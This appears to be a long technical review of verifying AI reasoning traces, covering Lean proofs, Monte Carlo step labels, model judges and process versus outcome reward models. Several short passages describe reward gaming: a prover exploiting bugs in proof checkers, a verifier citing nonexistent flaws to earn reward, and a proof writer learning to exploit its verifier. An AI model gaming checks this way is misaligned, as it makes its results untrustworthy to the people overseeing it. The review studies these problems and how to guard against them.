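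Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in a similar way, from about a million problems that a language model had translated into formal statements. A wrong translation does little harm in training, because although the statement may not match the original problem, a proof of it is still a sound example of how to prove something. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six. A companion program solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

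By late 2026, AI systems were writing formal proofs millions of lines long. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 13 million lines, and de Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the theorem statement in the proof matches the one that experts had vetted in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

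Ordinary research is changing too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof, but worry that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

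### Flaws in the checking software

A prover that cannot find a proof might find a bug in the checker instead. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a long-standing problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the bug report.

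In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A search with a security-focused AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it does not cover compiler bugs. Breitner, who led this work, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Anyone who filters traces can easily run several checkers on every proof, so checker bugs are probably the smallest of the risks.

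### When the translation is wrong

If the formal statement differs from the claim in the trace, Lean checks the wrong claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting Lean proofs, includes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it can't be proved because Lean's natural numbers include 0, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample.

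A mistranslation like this produces a false negative, because a sound step goes unproved. One of the worked examples in Liu and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o contains such a mistranslation. The original step sets x = 2 and correctly finds a = −3, but the Lean version sets x = 3, from which a = −3 does not follow.

Mistranslations that leave the statement true are more dangerous, because the filter then accepts a step it has not checked. Liu and colleagues print a proof meant to support the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is. The problem concerns the six-digit number 21420N, where N is the last digit. The Lean statement covers only this number, not the general rule, and writes it as 21420 + N instead of 214200 + N. Both numbers obey the rule, so the proof still succeeds.

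Trace B could pass in the same way. The obvious translation of its bad step is 48 − 12 = 36, which is true. The mistake is in the reason given for the step, and the translation omits that reason unless the translator also states that the discount equals the price of a ticket and asks for a proof.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge how well their 30,809 Lean statements matched the steps, and it rated 80.9% good and 18.6% poor. They cite good-match rates of 72% and 93.5% from two earlier projects, but those projects translated whole problem statements, so the rates are not directly comparable. If the prover succeeded as often on poor translations as on good ones, nearly a fifth of the proofs would be of the wrong statement. That estimate depends on a small model's judgement, and current translators are probably better than GPT-4o.

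Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that, in research mathematics, a Lean proof does not show that the accompanying text is right, because a model that has a correct formal statement can prove it by any valid route. Their main example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI fully formulated in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Bastounis and colleagues find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This is no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked, but it matters for filtering, where people want to judge the text.

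They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem). This worst-case result implies that no translator can be right about every text, but it doesn't show how often one will fail on a line of school algebra.

### What formal languages leave out

A filter that keeps only proved traces favours subjects that the library covers well. Only 873 of the statements in *Safe*, or 3%, concern geometry, although geometry problems make up about 12% of the MATH training set. Some of the difference may come from geometry problems whose steps are plain arithmetic. But Liu and colleagues say that Lean can have trouble expressing geometry. Their prover succeeded on 72% of the geometry statements, compared with 82% in number theory.

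In research mathematics, even stating a theorem can take a lot of new code. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and as of mid-November nobody was known to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the statement false.

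A paper's Lean code also may not cover its main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, so these are gaps in coverage rather than mistranslations. A filter that checked only whether the code compiles would still count them as verified. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers. None of the three had Lean code, but neither did more than half of all the papers, so this could easily be chance.

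Software is the most promising field for formal proof outside mathematics, because programs are already written in a formal language. The obstacle used to be labour. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Language models can now do much of the proof work, though someone still has to specify what the program should do.

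Law and medicine have no counterpart to Mathlib, so Feng and colleagues have to generate premises for each trace. A language model then judged these premises and rejected 16% of the commonsense ones in tax law. In the biomedical set, it judged 13% of the premises attributed to a source document to be unsupported by that document. Z3 can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises, but in these fields a model or a person still has to decide whether to accept the premises.

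## The case for letting models judge the steps

Supporters of model judges agree that step labels are worth having, but think people are too slow and expensive to supply enough of them. Human labels also go out of date, because a new generator makes different mistakes from the one whose traces people labelled. A model can start labelling the new traces immediately, though it is hard to know whether its labels are right.

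### Monte Carlo labels

One early approach avoids judging the steps at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that can lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a model the problem and the trace up to that step, and have it write N different continuations. If c of the N continuations end in the correct answer, the step gets one of two labels:

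soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels, after the technique of estimating a quantity from random samples. Nobody has to read the trace, but the method needs an answer key and a lot of computation. With N = 8, a ten-step trace takes 80 continuations. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With N = 4, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time.

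Suppose a trace for the ticket problem begins with 4 × 12 = 46. If three of the N = 8 continuations correct the slip and reach 36, the wrong step gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375 and a hard label of 1. In an olympiad problem, a correct step may leave most of the difficulty ahead. If all eight continuations then fail, the step gets 0 under both rules. The labels measure how likely the model that writes the continuations is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct.

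Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem. If a model reaches the right answer from a given step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in N continuations is 1 − 0.9^N. That is 34% for N = 4, 57% for N = 8 and 99.9% for N = 64, whether the step is a repairable mistake or a correct step in a hard problem. The method therefore rejects many correct steps when N is small and accepts nearly every repairable mistake when N is large. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the hard labels became less accurate as N rose above 4, which they attribute to false positives.

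Monte Carlo labels also miss the mistake in trace B, which subtracts 12 from 48 "because a ticket costs 12". Almost every continuation from that step will end in the correct answer, 36, so the bad step gets a label close to 1, just as the whole trace passes a final-answer filter.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a model trained on such labels is a value model, which predicts future success, and not a PRM. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, found that a PRM was better at detecting errors early in a trace and a value model was better later on. They trained one model to give both scores and added them. When the combined score guided a search through partial solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 3.8 points higher than with a PRM alone.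 An estimate of future success can help decide which unfinished trace to continue, but it is a poor reason to reject a step.

### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

The obvious alternative is to have a language model read each step and decide whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared PRMs trained on model-judge, Monte Carlo and human labels. They tested them on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the earliest wrong step in a trace or report that there is none. Its traces come from twelve Qwen and Llama models, on problems from grade-school to olympiad level. If a is the share of flawed traces in which a judge finds the right step, and b is the share of sound traces that it passes, its score is

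F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and therefore scores 0.

All the PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team's own Monte Carlo labels covered the same 860,000 traces as the model-judge labels, which came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The human labels came from PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Labelled traces | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
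|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, with the least data. However, PRM800K contains different traces as well as different labels, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. Monte Carlo and model-judge labels were compared on the same traces, and the judge's labels did better overall. Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9), where continuations usually succeed. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41% of the sound traces, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97%. This gap would be expected if Monte Carlo labelling marks correct steps in hard problems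 as wrong.

Among the PRMs trained on the Qwen team's data and PRM800K, best-of-8 accuracy ranks the labels in the opposite order. The differences are small, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat every PRM in the table. Best-of-8 also does not reward a PRM for rejecting traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In 259 such traces from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 1.2% and the one trained on human labels in 28.2%.

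Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the traces for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the data survived, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 72-billion-parameter PRM, which used this filter, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and found the error in 64.5% of the right-answer traces from Omni-MATH. Requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct made the results worse. They therefore recommend the "any success" rule for anyone who has to rely on Monte Carlo labels, even though it accepts repairable mistakes.

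### Writing a critique before the verdict

The PRMs in that comparison read a trace and output a number for each step. A critique-writing PRM first examines the steps in writing, so it can redo a calculation or test a claim before giving a verdict. In the Qwen team's results, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to write critiques, while the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. The difference in size may explain part of that gap. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) controlled for size in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* by prompting one 4-billion-parameter model in two ways. It scored 63.8 when it reasoned before labelling the steps and 47.5 when it gave only labels.

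GenPRM and ThinkPRM, two of the best-known critique-writing PRMs, were trained on critiques written by larger models. Their developers filtered these critiques using Monte Carlo estimates or human step labels, so the method still depended on the older sources of labels. Fan and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 77.6 on ProcessBench and the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scores 59.1.

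A judge can also use tools. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run Python code while it checks a solution. The model has two roles: working forwards from the premises to test whether each step follows, and working backwards from the answer to test whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. They rank solutions by the probability the model gives to the verdict "True". With 128 solutions to choose from on MATH-500, the trained judge reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model used as a judge and 70.2% for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

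### Labels that Lean has checked

Formal proof can supply labels for training a judge that reads ordinary text, so no one has to translate traces into Lean when using the judge. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching piece of Lean code. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Steps before the first piece of code that failed were labelled correct, and the step with that code and all later steps were labelled incorrect. The researchers then used a second model call to determine whether the fault was in the mathematics or only in the code. The final set has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

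The "incorrect" labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed some of the steps without seeing their labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled "incorrect" to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were correct steps whose Lean code had failed for formal reasons.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on this data and another on PRM800K, for the same number of updates. Both copies write out their reasoning before labelling the steps. The table gives their scores in October 2026, along with those of commercial models that received the same instructions:

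| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, human labels (PRM800K) | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean-checked labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
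| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 47.1 |

The ProcessBench column gives F1, and the PRMBench column gives accuracy in finding the first error. The other two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound proofs and on flawed ones. Guessing would score 50 on this measure, but a model can score lower because unreadable output counts as wrong.

The Lean-checked labels did better than the human ones on every benchmark here except ProcessBench. This may be partly because the Lean-checked labels came from proofs, and Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench also consist of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test a model judge's labels on the same proofs, so the benefit of Lean remains unclear.

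Training on the same human-labeled dataset produced a ProcessBench score of 56.5 in the Qwen team's experiment and 83.0 in the human-label row. Qwen3-4B scored 74.3 before any of this training, so most of the improvement seems to come from stronger models that write out their checks rather than from better labels.

### ProcessBench and harder tests

ProcessBench may have little left to measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, scored 87.9 in the Qwen team's tests, higher than any of the 2026 models in the table. The prompts differed, but o1-mini is unlikely to be better than those models at checking school and competition maths. The remaining disagreements may largely concern what counts as an error. ProcessBench, for example, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The developers also discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few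 annotators agreed.

PRMBench is even harder to interpret. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench's developers had language models insert errors into solutions and people check the results. Some error types concern simplicity, so a judge of correctness could reasonably accept a step that the benchmark marks as wrong. A small untrained model and the strongest commercial ones all score between 42 and 49, which suggests that the labels limit the scores more than mathematical ability does.

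The models' scores differ more on the proof benchmarks. Hard2Verify is the set of olympiad solutions that took Pandit and colleagues more than 500 hours to label. IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 problems, and here a judge only has to decide whether each proof is fully correct. The best model scores about 85 on both.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. When judges only had to decide whether a proof was valid, GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 of 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. When judges also had to explain and locate the errors, the top score was lower, at 65.1, achieved by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures probably understate how well judges do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a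 model verifier had been inconsistent. Still, a judge that accepts most invalid proofs would be a poor filter for difficult material.

Most tests of this kind are about mathematics. Besides *LSR-Ben*, one exception is MR-Ben, which also covers logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

### Rewarding a judge only for the outcome

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues showed that a judge can get better at checking steps without any step labels in its training. Their method, TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), works like this:

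1. The judge reads a problem and a finished trace, without the correct answer.
2. It writes out its reasoning, then labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right.
3. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. The step labels do not affect the reward.
4. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, then reinforces or discourages the whole response, including the step labels.

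The idea is that checking the steps is often the best way to predict whether the answer is right, so training should favour responses that check the steps well. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when the predictions of an outcome reward model trained only on final answers came to match human step labels fairly well.

Using 3,200 traces, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of the Thinking version from 60.3 to 85.2. No other trained PRM Fan and colleagues tested scored as high as 85.2, including the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model. But the Thinking version's starting score is suspiciously low. The model started at only 52.1 on the grade-school problems, although it can solve 80% of the problems from AIME 2026. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the task's format and conventions.

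The gain depended largely on the written reasoning. A version that gave only labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, compared with 13.9 for the version that reasoned first. Better problem-solving does not explain the gain, because when Fan and colleagues used ordinary RLVR to train the Instruct version to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8.

Fan and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

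information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

Here D is whether the final answer is right, Y is the set of true step labels, and R is what the judge's network represents before it starts to reason. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning, the second depends on how often the judge's final prediction is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the true step labels were known. Suppose the final answer is initially as likely to be right as wrong (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the true step labels would still leave a 5% chance of error (0.29 bits). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.24 bits about the steps. The bound does not guarantee that the judge's written labels are correct.

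It indicates where the method should work less well. If the judge can guess the outcome from superficial features, the first term is small and the reasoning need not contain any information about the steps. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions improved quickly while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The third term is large when the steps provide little information about the outcome, which is common in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS improved average accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to at most 49.1%.

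Another concern is that the reward gives no credit for catching the bad step in a trace that reaches the right answer. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 259 of the 759 flawed traces reach the right answer. A judge that missed all 259 but made no other mistakes would score 79.4. The Thinking version scored 80.0 after training, so it must still catch some of them, and probably many, since it surely makes other mistakes.

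Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the Instruct version's critiques of 60 traces. The critiques identified the first error in 47 traces and explained it correctly in 38 of those. A correct label therefore does not always reflect a correct diagnosis of the mistake.

### Grading proofs without a final answer

TIPS and Monte Carlo labels need final answers that someone can check, which most proofs do not have. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous and complete proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier lists the problems with a proof and then scores it. If its output has the right format, its reward is 1 −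 |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

With this reward, a verifier can get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing flaws that don't exist. DeepSeek had the experts grade the verifier's critiques, then trained a meta-verifier on those grades to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

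The verifier then provided the reward for training a proof writer. A proof writer trained this way can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. At first, people labelled these proofs with help from the verifier's critiques. DeepSeek later automated the labelling by collecting many critiques of each proof, having the meta-verifier check them, and giving the proof the lowest score that enough valid critiques supported. If no critique found a real problem, the proof got a score of 1. This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek says that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

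The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded those proofs. People had also scored the first proofs and critiques and checked the automatic labels, but they did not have to label every proof in between.

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues used a similar method for university mathematics, with about 2,000 expert annotations. Their annotators read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake, because a harmless slip may come before an error that ruins the proof. They marked which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair. During training, another model compared the verifier's critiques with the experts' analyses. This second model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but only because it had an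 expert analysis to compare against.

The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If the checks were independent and each missed a fatal error 40% of the time, all eight would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But if each passed a sound proof 97% of the time, the system would accept only 78% of sound proofs. In practice the checks are not independent, because the same model makes them all and may overlook the same error every time. The system's F1 was 82.1 on proofs held back from training, well above GPT-5.5's score.

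Yang and colleagues warn that errors become more correlated as feedback relies less on independent evidence. The work on Lean-checked labels illustrates the risk, because Claude models wrote the proofs and another Claude model audited the labels. Human grades remain the usual reference for such systems. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each.

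## Which filter finds more correct answers

When an answer key exists, a final-answer filter finds every correct answer its checker can parse, so a step filter cannot find more. The dispute is about problems without known answers, where an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM) has to choose among the generator's traces. Researchers compare the two on test problems with known answers, which they withhold from both models, and count how often each model picks a trace with a correct final answer.

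The two best-known comparisons reached different results. Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference on grade-school problems in 2022, and a year later Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage on harder problems for the process reward model (PRM), which is trained on human step checks.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 traces from a 70-billion-parameter model for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. To estimate trace error rates, they had people read 200 traces from each system that reached the correct answer.

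The first comparison tested two ways to train the generator. One copy of the model started from five worked examples and trained on its own traces that reached the right answer. A second copy learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. With majority voting, the first copy had a final-answer error rate of 23.5% and the second 22.3%, a gap of about 16 problems. The first copy needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while the second needed hundreds. But the first copy's trace error rate was higher, at 19.8% compared with 11.4%.

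That result sets a final-answer filter against human writing, not against human checking. For a fairer test of the filters, one can hold the generator fixed and change only the way of choosing among its traces:

| Generator | Choice of trace | Final-answer error | Trace error rate (range between raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
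| Trained on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitates human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitates human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitates human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

Both reward models are far better than majority voting, and they perform about equally well. The PRM leads by 0.7 points in final answers, or nine problems, and by about two traces in 200 in trace error. Both leads could easily be due to chance. Each trace-error range runs from the share of traces in which both raters found an error to the share in which at least one did. These ranges are so wide that even the gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is less certain than it looks.

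Uesato and colleagues had human labels for only 1,560 traces, too few to train a large model from scratch, so they made the PRM by training the finished ORM further on the step labels. They therefore measured how much a small number of step labels adds to an ORM, and on these problems the labels added little.

Poor step labels can give worse results than no step labels. Uesato and colleagues also tried a rule that labels steps by matching their intermediate numbers, without human judgement. A reward model trained on these labels gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, slightly worse than the plain ORM.

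### Why the ORM came to resemble a PRM

The ORM was trained on final-outcome labels and no step labels. On a set of human-labelled traces, however, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-outcome labels only 77% of the time.

Part of the reason is that ORM training averages over many traces. A sound opening line usually leads to the right answer, so the ORM scores it as correct even in a trace that goes wrong later, and a human would label the line the same way.

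This cannot be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues saw the same pattern when they looked only at the last step. At that point the ORM has the whole trace as input, and the two kinds of label differ only for traces that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the ORM to learn than computing the answer internally and comparing it with the trace's answer, so learning to check the steps is the simplest way to predict the outcome.

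They warn against generalising from this. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a model that detects wrong steps will predict outcomes well. This reason for an ORM to resemble a PRM would not apply where bad conduct can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users.

The ORM and PRM also performed similarly in other tests from the same study. When the imitation-trained system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Using the ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which are unlike the training problems, the error was 65.4% with the ORM, 67.7% with the PRM and 67.6% with majority voting.

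Uesato and colleagues then trained the imitation-based generator further on the traces each reward model picked. Final-answer error fell to 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM.

### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues built both reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 problems from MATH, with 1,860 traces per problem. The trace with the highest PRM score had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. Selecting by PRM score gave 29 more correct answers than selecting by ORM score, and this lead grew as the number of traces increased.

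Lightman and colleagues give an example of how a PRM can beat a majority vote. The problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator does correctly in about 0.1% of attempts, so one would expect about two correct traces among 1,860. A majority vote has almost no chance of choosing the correct answer, −√3, but the PRM gave a correct trace the highest score. They chose this example because it is striking, but they report that the PRM regularly found correct traces for problems the generator solves only a few percent of the time.

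Sampling more traces also makes a reward model more likely to score an incorrect trace highest. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of traces grew, much as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their verifier, but the PRM's accuracy did not fall. The PRM was more accurate than the ORM at every level of difficulty.

GPT-4 may have seen some MATH problems in pretraining, so Lightman and colleagues also used exams published after its training data had been collected. Each method chose among 100 traces:

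| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition maths) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on all four tests, including physics and chemistry, although its step labels all came from mathematics. The ORM's small overall lead over majority voting comes entirely from the AMC. On the three AP exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting, so part of the PRM's lead over it there is due to the ORM's poor performance.

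### Unequal training data

The two reward models were trained on different traces, so these results do not show that step labels caused the difference. The PRM was trained on the 75,000 traces in PRM800K, most of which were convincing but reached a wrong answer. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled traces per problem. This set was more than ten times as large as PRM800K and shared no traces with it.

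Lightman and colleagues did this because PRM800K has so few correct answers that an ORM trained on it could do well by calling nearly everything wrong. Adding the PRM800K traces to the ORM's random ones did not help. Each model therefore represents their best effort with one kind of label, so the comparison is useful but is not a controlled experiment.

For a controlled one, they would have needed people to label a great many more traces. They used the large PRM in place of the people. The reward models in this second study started from much smaller base models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4. Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 traces per problem and labelled the same traces in three ways:

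- **By final answer.** The trace is correct if its answer matches the key.
- **By the large PRM, whole trace.** The trace is correct if the large PRM accepts every step.
- **By the large PRM, step by step.** Each step gets a label, up to and including the first one the large PRM rejects.

The large PRM rejected a step if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. Lightman and colleagues then had each small reward model choose among 500 traces per problem.

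Step-by-step labels gave the best results at every amount of training data, followed by the large PRM's whole-trace labels and then by final-answer labels. The PRM's whole-trace labels differ from final-answer labels mainly on traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so their advantage comes largely from removing those false positives. Compared with whole-trace labels, step labels add only the position of the first mistake, which improved results further.

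This is good evidence that accurate step labels are more useful than final-answer labels on the same traces. It is weaker evidence about human labels. The large PRM applies one standard to every trace, whereas people often disagree about where the first error is. But the large PRM also misses some errors that a careful person might catch. Lightman and colleagues did not compare human step labels with final-answer labels on the same traces, and they did not train a generator with reinforcement learning.

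The 2.6-fold gain from choosing which traces to label, a method known as active learning, also comes from this small-scale study. The procedure was:

1. Train a small PRM on one trace per problem.
2. Use it to score 1,000 further traces per problem.
3. Fill 80% of the labelling budget with the highest-scoring traces that have a wrong answer.
4. Fill the other 20% with the highest-scoring traces that remain, whatever their answer.
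5. Label them with the large PRM and train a new reward model on the result.

Lightman and colleagues estimated the 2.6-fold gain by comparing the slopes of the learning curves for chosen and random traces. The gain seemed to shrink at 200 traces per problem, perhaps because that is already a fifth of the pool. Retraining the small PRM during selection, as they had done when collecting PRM800K, made the process unstable and didn't improve the results. If the 2.6-fold gain carried over to the large models, the PRM's 75,000 traces would be equivalent to about 195,000 random ones, still far fewer than the ORM had.

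### Does scale explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues think their results are consistent with those of Uesato and colleagues. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale study, training on a few step-labelled traces led to similar accuracy as training on many outcome-labelled ones. They think Uesato and colleagues compared the methods in this range, and they expect the PRM to outperform the outcome-trained model once it has more labels.

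With 96 traces for each of about 7,100 training problems, Uesato and colleagues' ORM had up to 680,000 labelled traces, over 400 times as many as the PRM's 1,560. In the later study, the ratio was closer to 16 to 1. The earlier PRM's tie with the ORM is little evidence that step labels are more efficient than outcome labels, because that PRM started with everything the ORM had learned and would probably have scored about as well with no step labels at all.

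Even the smallest training set in the small-scale study has one trace per problem. If it used every training problem, that is around 12,000 traces, eight times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. The two papers also differed in their problems, their base models and how they chose traces for labelling. Testing the explanation would require varying only the number of human step labels, and nobody has done that.

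A later result suggests that many human labels are not enough by themselves. In the Qwen team's comparison, a PRM trained on PRM800K's many human labels did slightly worse than majority voting at choosing among eight traces. Those labels were for GPT-4's traces, but the PRM had to rank traces from a different generator. Lightman and colleagues' PRM ranked traces from the same generator that had produced its training data, and it chose among 1,860 of them, which left much more room to beat a vote. I would guess that the match between labelled traces and ranked ones matters about as much as the number of labels, though neither study isolates the effect of that match.

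### When outcome labels are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the loss from using outcome labels to learn about steps is modest, even though each label gives only one bit for a whole trace.

In their model, every step earns a reward and the value of a trace is the sum. With step supervision the learner receives each reward, and with outcome supervision it receives only the total. Their method looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, then uses these estimates as if they were real step labels. For a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, the error in its predicted average reward is at most about

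H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

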